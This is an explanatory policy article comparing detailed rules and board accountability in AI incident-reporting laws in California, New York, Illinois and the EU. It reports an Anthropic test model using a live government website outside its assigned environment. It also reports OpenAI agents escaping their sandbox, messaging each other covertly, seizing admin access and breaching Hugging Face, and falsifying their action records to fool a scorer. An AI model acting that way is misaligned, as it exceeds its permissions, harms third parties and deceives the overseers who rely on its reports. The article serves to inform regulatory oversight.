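# Detailed rules versus board accountability in mandatory safety reporting by AI developers

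## What is the choice between detailed rules and board accountability?

Mandatory safety reporting requires companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) to tell a public authority when one of their systems causes or nearly causes serious harm, or slips out of their control. Some governments also want to require companies to get someone's agreement before releasing a new model. Lawmakers can write either duty in detail, with a list of events, a deadline and a form, or they can state it in a sentence or two and hold the company's directors and senior executives accountable for the result. Regulators in finance, medicine and aviation have used versions of both methods for decades, but AI law is young and legislators are still choosing between them.

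### The companies and what only they know

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers usually identify them by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites thresholds of 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump has since rescinded. The paper adds that computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself only a proxy for risk, so the threshold serves as a first filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls such thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advises governments to plan on revising or replacing them.

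Many of these companies publish a safety framework, a document on how they assess and limit severe risks. It typically describes which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, what safeguards it will add if a model has them, and when it would pause. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. The best scored 34% and the worst 8%. Much of the wording was hedged with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", which makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken a commitment.

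An incident report is a notice to an authority that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or escaped its developer's control. The trigger is the legal definition of the event that starts the duty to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its own working definition covers both harm and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

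A duty to get approval before release means the company can't deploy a model until someone with the power to refuse has agreed. The approver may be inside the company, on its board or a safety committee, or outside it, in a government agency. Unlike a report, which describes something that has already happened, an approval rests on a forecast. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read did not make clear who held the final decision or a veto.

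Both duties exist because governments cannot see much for themselves. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts an episode that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and used that instead, submitting 20 incomplete applications across May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government. An official with only the department's records would have seen some unfinished forms. Anthropic had the information that explained them, including the test instructions and the failure of the practice page.

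According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research institute GovAI, the public learned of recent incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, government evaluators and companies that AI agents had breached. Voluntary databases fill little of this gap. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but these covered only tangible harm from systems already in use, not near misses. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where regulators may inspect every part of a new aircraft technology, and with finance, where regulators get privileged access to new products.

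The shortage of information also makes it hard to write good law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government may lock in rules that do not work if it acts early, or leave people exposed if it waits. Reporting duties partly address this by producing evidence for later rules, but the companies that hold the evidence have a reason to withhold some of it.

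### Two separate scales

Rule density is how much of a duty lawmakers fix in advance in specific, checkable terms, such as triggers, deadlines, required fields and numerical limits. Board accountability means making a company's directors, or named executives who answer to them, responsible for safety and its disclosure, with consequences if they fail. The four combinations show that a law can have more of one without having less of the other, though people often talk as if it couldn't.

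| | Weak board accountability | Strong board accountability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low rule density** | "Developers must report serious incidents promptly." The company owes the duty and no individual answers for it. | The same sentence, but a named director faces a fine or a ban if the company stays silent about a serious incident. |
| **High rule density** | The company must report any event on a statutory list within 15 days, on a set form. A late report costs the company a fine. | The same list, deadline and form, but a named executive signs each report and faces a personal penalty if it is false. |

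Density can also vary within a single duty. A law may set an exact deadline for reporting an event that it barely defines, or define the event in detail but require the report only "without undue delay".

### Rules, standards and plans that companies write themselves

The first scale is based on an older distinction in legal theory between rules and standards. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour. If the law instead sets a standard, such as driving at a reasonable speed, a court or regulator decides afterwards whether 90 was reasonable in the rain. The accepted economic account of the choice is Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), in which rules usually cost more to write and standards usually cost more to apply.

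*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates two features of law that are easily confused: how finely it distinguishes between kinds of behaviour, and when someone supplies that detail. A speed limit is set in advance but makes few distinctions, whereas a court that weighs a dozen circumstances after a crash applies much more detail. Rule density is high only when lawmakers supply fine detail in advance.

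People writing about AI usually describe the same contrast as rules versus principles. Schuett and colleagues treat it as a spectrum. A principle might read "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", while a rule would specify the protocol for testing a model. Specific rules give companies certainty and are easier to enforce than principles, but they are less adaptable, become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and moving towards rules as knowledge grows. They acknowledge that this depends on several assumptions, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. A reader who doubts those assumptions has reason to prefer more rules from the start.

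Management-based regulation sits between rules and standards. The law requires a company to write and follow its own safety plan, but doesn't dictate what the plan contains. As with a rule, there are specific commitments in advance, but the company writes them, and an authority may later judge whether they were good enough. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that this approach suits AI because the technology is too varied and changes too fast for fixed prescriptions. For example, banning the use of race as a variable in a model may achieve little, since the model can pick up the same pattern from postcodes. The paper cites cuts in toxic pollution and food poisoning after governments required similar plans elsewhere, but concedes that good results are never guaranteed. It also supports adding a few precise rules, such as requiring a chatbot to give a crisis hotline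 when a user asks how to self-harm.

A law that requires developers to have and follow a safety framework is management-based regulation, but it does not by itself make the board accountable. The company owes the duty and is liable if it breaks its own plan. Whether any director or executive is also liable is a separate decision for lawmakers.

### What a board does, and how law reaches it

In most companies the shareholders elect a board of directors. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest decisions, and oversees the company's main risks. It typically meets several times a year, and managers run the company in between. The chief executive often sits on the board, but many directors have other jobs and know the business mostly from the papers managers send them. This creates a second information gap inside the company, since the board can report only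 the information it receives.

The law holds directors and executives accountable in three main ways. The first is company law, which imposes duties on directors, including a duty of oversight. They must set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board and act on what it shows. The leading case in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, is the 1996 *Caremark* decision. Directors owe this duty to the company, so shareholders normally enforce it by suing on the company's behalf, and a safety regulator has no part in the case. The shareholders must also show bad faith, which is much harder than showing that the board did a poor job.

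Under personal regulatory liability, a statute lets the authority fine a named individual, ban them from the industry or, in some regimes, prosecute them. In British banking, for example, the Senior Managers Regime gives each senior manager a written list of responsibilities, and regulators can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

Attestation is narrower. A named person signs a statement that a report is complete and true, and faces penalties if it is not. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company listed in the United States must certify its regular financial reports, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. Attestation covers only written reports, so it does little about an incident if nobody wrote a report on it.

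### One duty written two ways

Suppose a legislature wants developers to tell the authority about serious loss of control of a model. A dense version might run as follows. (A model's weights are the trained numbers that make it up, so whoever has the weights has the model.)

> A frontier developer must notify the authority within 15 days of discovering that one of its models, without the developer's permission, (a) acted on a computer system outside its assigned environment, (b) copied its own weights, or (c) kept running for more than ten minutes after an employee ordered it to stop. If the event poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours. The notice must give the date, which clause the event meets, a short plain description, and whether the model was in internal use.

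The deadlines and the four fields follow the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI; the three triggers are an illustration. As a board duty, the same aim might read:

> The board of a frontier developer must make sure the company detects serious loss of control of its models and promptly reports it to the authority. The board must name one director who is accountable for this duty. The authority may fine that director, or bar them from office, if they did not take reasonable steps to carry it out.

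Under the dense version, the visa forms look reportable through clause (a), because the model acted on a live government website. But if the test had given the model access to the open web, the developer's lawyers could argue that it never left its assigned environment. It is also unclear when the reporting deadline would fall. The filings took place in May and August, and the 15 days run from "discovering" the event, which could mean the day an engineer first saw an odd log entry or the day the company understood it. Better drafting would fix both problems, but the list would still miss some alarming events. For example, a model that talks an employee into switching off a monitoring tool meets none of the three clauses.

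The board version covers the persuaded employee without any amendment. Its weak points are the words "serious", "promptly" and "reasonable steps", whose meaning is settled only when somebody judges the board afterwards. "Loss of control" is also vague. Apollo Research noted on its *Global Policy* page in November 2025 that policymakers still had no uniform definition of it. Acting in good faith, one board might regard 20 unprocessed forms as a curiosity and another might regard them as a warning worth reporting the same day. The authority would then receive reports that it could not easily compare. If it received none, it would not know whether nothing had happened or the board had set a high threshold for reporting.

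Legislators face the same trouble when they define loss of control. The California law counts it as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists "loss of control" without requiring harm. One commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, reads that as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment, with a federal report due within 72 hours each time. Under that reading, the bill would set a precise deadline but leave the trigger for reporting very open.

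Lawmakers could also combine the two drafts and have the named director sign each notice. The director would then be accountable for reporting every event on the list, but no one would be responsible for reporting other events unless the general duty also stayed in force.

### Deterring abuse and producing useful disclosure

Abuse here means hiding incidents, slanting reports, exploiting gaps in the rules, or releasing a model despite evidence that it is unsafe. A law deters abuse if decision-makers expect to lose more from it than they gain. Suppose a decision-maker gains G by hiding an incident, the chance of detection is p, and the penalty costs them F. Someone who cares only about the payoff will hide the incident when G is greater than p × F. If the gain is $10 million and the chance of detection is one in ten, the penalty must exceed $100 million to deter them.

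Detailed rules could mainly raise p, the probability of a penalty, because a missed deadline or an empty field is easy to prove. Board accountability could mainly raise F, the size of the penalty, because a fine on the company falls largely on its shareholders, while a ban falls on the person who made the decision. Either approach could also backfire. Under detailed rules, a company faces no penalty for failing to report an event just outside the list. Under board accountability, a director who fears for their career may have more to gain from silence. The number of reports is a poor measure of which effect is larger, since a fall may mean fewer incidents or more hiding.

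Disclosure is useful if someone outside the company can act on it. Kolt and colleagues envision developers strengthening their own safeguards after reading about a rival's failure, and officials commissioning new tests or changing a rule. To make this possible, a report has to be true, arrive in time, explain how the failure happened, and be similar enough to other companies' reports to allow comparison. A company could fill the description field honestly and on time with "Model accessed an external system; access revoked", but outsiders would learn nothing useful because the entry doesn't explain how the failure happened.

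The deterrence and disclosure tests also apply to approval before release. Deterrence then depends on whether a company can release a model against the evidence, and disclosure depends on whether the person with the power to refuse saw that evidence before deciding.

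## What do current laws require of AI developers and their boards?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted laws that require frontier developers to report serious incidents, though New York's takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Congress has not passed an equivalent. The four regimes specify much more about who must report and how soon than about how safe a model must be, and they require even less of boards. The most specific instructions for directors are in a voluntary code that forms part of the EU's regime.

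The American laws also share an approach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus on having developers implement and publish safety frameworks. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts take the same approach.

### Whom California's law covers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. By the following month, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, was recommending it as a national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

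Coverage under the Act depends on computing and revenue thresholds, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only a handful of models currently meet the computing threshold, but analysts project that about 30 will by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

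The Act requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with a huge model and little revenue must therefore report these incidents to the state, but faces no fine under the Act if it doesn't.

### What California counts as an incident

The Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
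2. Harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

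The first three kinds all require harm. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt, the first kind does not apply. Only the fourth kind covers near misses, and it is the hardest to apply, because the company has to judge whether the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The law is therefore more precise about disasters that no company could hide for long than about warnings that only the company can see. The threshold is also high. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when models OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the state found that the breach did not meet the threshold.

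Developers must report a qualifying event to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the event poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority may be the police rather than the Office of Emergency Services.

The Act requires little after the first notice. A developer that learns more "may file an amended report", according to the codified section on Counsel Stack, a legal database, but doesn't have to. It can therefore lawfully file one short, honest but uninformative report and nothing more. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will not see them. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. That report may show how many incidents occurred, but another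 developer would struggle to learn from it how any one of them happened.

### The safety framework and its level of detail

Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The Act lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that apply beyond them, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the response to incidents. Developers supply the content for each topic themselves. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill noted that it prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

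This is management-based regulation, and it gives a company's lawyers a reason to be vague, because a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. If the framework promises to pause training when a model passes a stated score on a hacking test, an official can check whether the company paused. The hedged phrases that Stelling and colleagues found commit a company to almost nothing. A company can also rewrite an awkward commitment if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

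California must now make choices that include which companies to cover, how much detail to expect from them and how to sort incident information, according to a November 2026 study by Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment. They expect these early decisions to shape how the state manages AI risk for years. They argue that companies should design their own risk practices, because they have most of the technical expertise, but must disclose the evidence behind those practices so that public bodies can verify their claims.

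That division of labour requires a minimum level of detail, though the state need not dictate test protocols, because nobody can verify a commitment that no conduct would contradict. A framework would have to name at least the tests, the results that trigger action, the action and who decides on it. Fixing the numbers in law as well would make companies easier to compare but risk entrenching a bad test, which is the other danger in the evidence dilemma.

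In addition to the framework, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part, before or when it releases a new model. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This second duty covers models that people outside the company don't use and so can't observe. The summary is due every three months unless the company specifies another "reasonable schedule". Because the duty applies to "any assessment", what the state learns depends on what the company chose to assess.

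### What reaches a Californian developer's board

SB 53 addresses directors mostly by implication. The ninth topic that a developer's framework must cover is "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out the rest of the framework. A company could meet this requirement with a board committee that can veto releases, or with a paragraph explaining that the head of safety reports to the chief executive. The Act doesn't require a board vote, a named accountable executive, or a signature certifying that an incident report is complete and true.

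The provision that expressly mentions directors concerns whistleblowers. A large developer must run a channel through which certain employees can anonymously report a substantial danger to the public or a breach of the Act. Employees who use it get monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

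This partly closes the information gap between managers and the board, because information from staff reaches directors even if the chief executive would prefer otherwise. It could also matter in a shareholder suit over the duty of oversight, since directors who received a warning cannot easily claim they didn't know about it. But the Act doesn't require them to respond to the warning.

The channel is open only to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments to the bill for narrowing eligibility. An engineer on a product team who discovers a concealed incident may fall outside the definition, but would still have some protection under California's general whistleblowing law, which the Act preserves.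 Covered employees have a strong remedy. Once they show that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

The company pays any penalties. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That maximum is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer, and a far smaller share of the market leaders' revenue. Even if detection were certain, a company would profit from hiding an incident whenever it gained more than $1 million by doing so, unless it also feared for its reputation or the Attorney General could count several violations in the same episode.

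### Attempts to change SB 53 in 2026

SB 53 remained unamended through the autumn of 2026, although even OpenAI had asked for an amendment. In August the company urged the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports. It proposed that the extension cover only conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information. The request came ten days before the legislative session closed on 31 August.

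Governor Gavin Newsom signed two related bills on 9 September. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes the bills' purpose as preventing companies from being solely responsible for evaluating their own technology. However, the bills mainly regulate auditors and don't add an audit duty to SB 53. The registration and independence requirements for auditors begin in 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

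On 18 November a panel convened by Newsom recommended going much further than current law. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Officials could order an emergency shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the panel would cut the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The 15-day rule stands for now, as legislators cannot introduce bills until 7 December.

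Nearly all of these proposals would add detailed rules or outside checks. None of the proposals that the governor's office and CalMatters list would hold a director or named executive accountable for a failure to report.

The Act's built-in review may not fix the incident triggers either. Each year the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this duty doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident. The Office of Emergency Services' only relevant rule-making power is to designate a federal reporting regime as equivalent or stricter and let companies comply with that instead.

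### New York's shorter deadline and dedicated office

New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then amended it to follow the structure and much of the wording of California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's.

The version of the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that broad standard, a court could have decided that a company should not have released a model. The amendments removed this provision, the boldest in the original bill, and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.

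New York has a stricter reporting deadline than California, giving developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a safety incident. The Act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, to receive reports, charge large developers for its costs and publish an annual report. The office can issue rules, so it can clarify what triggers a report or add a required field without waiting for the legislature. New York's rules may therefore become more detailed after the Act takes effect, though how much more will depend on the office.

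Large developers must also tell the office who owns them. This helps officials trace who controls a company, but an owner may not be the person who decided to conceal an incident. As in California, the penalties apply to the developer.

### Illinois and the compulsory audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, after the Illinois House passed it unanimously. The act is modeled on California's SB 53 and shares its main components, which Mondaq lists as transparency reports, safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It adds the first US requirement for annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Wiener's earlier California bill, SB 1047, included third-party audits, but Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 left the audits out.

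The audit addresses a weakness in the other two states' laws. A developer in California must follow its own framework, but officials have no routine way to find out whether it does. An auditor who reads test logs and interviews staff raises the chance of detecting a violation (p in the deterrence test). If the findings reach the board, an audit could also give directors an account of the company's safety work that managers did not write.

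Audits can't do much about vagueness. If auditors measure a company against its own framework, a company whose framework is full of hedges will pass. Auditors may also go easy on a client they want to keep. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, CalMatters reports. Newsom's panel therefore suggested that the state might assign auditors instead of letting companies choose their own.

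All three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, so companies cannot avoid them by moving headquarters. Once New York's Act is in force, developers will have to meet its 72-hour deadline for any event that California's law also covers. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit all three laws.

Commentators disagree about whether this common model is strong enough. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three laws and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. It adds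 that all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety promises or found ways around them over the past two years, and that no external standard prevented this.

The objection is a fair criticism of the three state laws. A developer can comply with SB 53 by accurately describing a weak programme and then carrying it out. But Bailey's point about pace is also valid, since a legislature that tried to define adequacy in 2025 would have been writing about models that are now obsolete. The EU has tried to avoid this problem by putting a broad obligation in the statute and most of the detail in a code.

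### The EU's duty to report

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to assess and mitigate systemic risks. This goes beyond the American duty to publish and follow a plan, because a provider that followed an ineffective plan could still be in breach. The article also requires the provider to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

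The Act defines a serious incident by its result:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Unlike California's list, this one has no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. It still fits frontier models badly because legislators wrote it for AI systems, the finished products that people use, and a model can do alarming things before it becomes part of any product. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, points out that "property" here appears to mean physical objects. A model that broke into a company's servers and copied its data might therefore cause no serious harm to property. The Commission recognised the mismatch in its guidelines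 and addressed it by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable.

The detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can choose to sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined.

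The code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines that depend on the type of harm. They run from the moment the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- **2 days** for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out of the company;
- **10 days** for a death;
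- **15 days** for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

A company must report an incident if a link to its model is reasonably likely, even without proof, so an ongoing investigation does not postpone the first report. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The reports must cover the chain of events, the harm, the company's response, a root cause analysis and any connected pattern of near misses.

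If a thief copied a model's weights and hurt nobody, a signatory would have to report the theft to the AI Office within five days and then explain how it happened. Under California's first trigger, the same company would not have to report the theft. If someone later died, the company could still file a single short statement.

### How the EU code divides responsibility

The code uses "management body" to mean a company's top leadership, both the directors who supervise and the executives who run the business. Signatories must divide four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk across the organisation, and the following arrangement is presumed to be sufficient. A committee of the supervising directors, such as a risk committee, or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages risk. Executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research, are responsible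 for managing it. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run the core business. An internal audit head or similar person gives the supervising directors assurance that the arrangement works.

An official could check most of this against an organisation chart. The code's governance rules are therefore fairly detailed, which shows that detailed rules and board accountability can be combined. Separating the third role is particularly useful for incident reporting, because the executive who monitors risk is not the one whose product launch a report would harm.

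But the code gives these people responsibilities without personal penalties for failing to meet them. If the risk committee never meets, the AI Office may conclude that the company has not complied, but it cannot fine the committee's chair or bar the chief risk officer from the industry, as a British banking regulator could.

The Commission has had enforcement powers against companies since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through experts, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines for intentional or negligent breaches can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, hundreds of times what California could seek for one violation. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before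 August 2025 into compliance.

None of the four regimes requires a developer to get an outside body's approval before releasing a model. SB 53's closest provision to an internal approval rule requires the framework to describe how the company reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy. The EU code is firmer, since signatories may proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves.

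The table places the regimes on the two scales. The level of detail varies within each law, so the second column separates reporting from the content of safety plans. Illinois's position on the board scale is based on its law's close similarity to California's.

| Regime | Rule density | Board accountability |
|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** (in force since January 2026) | **Medium.** Reporting has exact deadlines and four listed triggers, though the near-miss trigger is vague. Companies write the content of their safety frameworks. | **Low.** Directors receive whistleblower reports every quarter, and the framework must cover internal governance. Only the company pays penalties. |
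| **New York, RAISE Act as amended** (in force from January 2027) | **Medium, and may rise.** The deadline is 72 hours, and a dedicated office can add rules. Companies write the content of their frameworks. | **Low.** The company must disclose its owners, but penalties fall on the developer. |
| **Illinois, SB 315** (signed July 2026) | **Medium.** It follows California's model and adds a compulsory annual audit by an independent third party. | **Probably low.** The audit may inform directors, but it is a duty of the company. |
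| **EU, AI Act with the Code of Practice** (enforceable since August 2026) | **Low in the Act, high in the code for reporting.** The code sets four graded deadlines, regular updates and a final report. Companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk. | **Medium for signatories.** The code divides risk duties between supervising directors and executives. Large fines fall on the company, and no individual faces a penalty. |

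## What did the 2026 breach of Hugging Face show about reporting duties?

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI told Hugging Face, the public and the European Commission within days. California officials later said that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the breach to the state. The law therefore did not cover a serious event, but OpenAI disclosed it anyway. How reassuring that is depends on what OpenAI's staff had seen in the weeks before.

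### From the first signs to disclosure

Most of the known dates come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Agents here are models that work through long tasks on their own.

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team sees agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another.
- **27 June:** A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to agents taking a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop.
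- **5 July:** After an outage, responders find that agents have gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI takes the service offline, blocks the known routes and resumes hacking tests on 7 July.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that an AI agent system has broken in. It does not know whose.
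- **20 July:** While following up a new alert from the day before, OpenAI finds evidence that its own models were probably responsible, and tells Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses the incident publicly.

### Noticing, understanding and reporting

A company can report an incident only after people notice it and understand what it means. OpenAI did badly at noticing the breach, worse at understanding the earlier signs, and fairly well at reporting once it knew.

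Hugging Face noticed the breach first. Its own detection system flagged the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company contained the attack and told law enforcement before it knew which model was involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The alert that led OpenAI to the breach came two days later and concerned different activity, because agents had by then moved on to attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure.

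The failure to understand the warning signs began earlier and did more damage. Staff saw warning signs three times in six weeks but did not treat them as one growing problem. Responders knew in June that agents were using an improvised message board, yet OpenAI writes that in early July the significance of this was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". OpenAI concedes that some of the early signs could have prompted an earlier response.

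On 6 July OpenAI did report the flaw its agents had found to the maker of the compromised software. Security teams have an established routine for reporting flaws in other companies' products, but they had none for reporting agents that were secretly working together.

### Why California's triggers did not apply

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a State Assembly hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The breach clearly did not meet three of SB 53's four triggers, but whether it met the fourth is debatable.

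The first trigger covers unauthorised access to a model's weights. In the Hugging Face breach, models got into other people's computers, and nobody was injured.

The second trigger requires that a catastrophic risk has materialised and caused harm. The models' conduct fits the definition of such a risk well, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But agents ran code on only 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, which is far below the Act's minimum for casualties or damage.

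The third trigger is loss of control. OpenAI had clearly lost control of the models, but again nobody was hurt.

The remaining trigger, deception of the developer, is the only one that requires no harm. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion looks narrower than that, because it covers tests designed to provoke the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. Agents were instructed to use only one specified flaw.

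METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that agents had also falsified parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined. The falsifications were meant to deceive the automated scorer, and every case the investigators found was a small experiment.

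A lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion does not apply. Some of the May activity also took place in training runs, which an exclusion for evaluations may not cover. The lawyer would still have to show that the agents were deceiving OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring, and that this demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. A company that would rather not report can easily deny either point. METR published its findings 16 days after the hearing, so Snow did not have them when he spoke.

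A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the high threshold, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is partly reasonable, because an office that received every security ticket from every developer would struggle to find the important ones. But OpenAI called this an unprecedented cyber incident, and a threshold that excludes it will exclude nearly every warning before a disaster.

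Senator Wiener's view seems to have shifted. In July he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill, would have covered the breach.

### What the EU required at the time

The Commission confirmed on 23 July that it had received a notification from OpenAI, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The AI Act's reporting duty already applied. The notification met the code of practice's five-day deadline if counted from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to the attack.

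OpenAI complied with the reporting duty ten days before anyone could enforce it. The Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August, so it could not yet have punished a late report.

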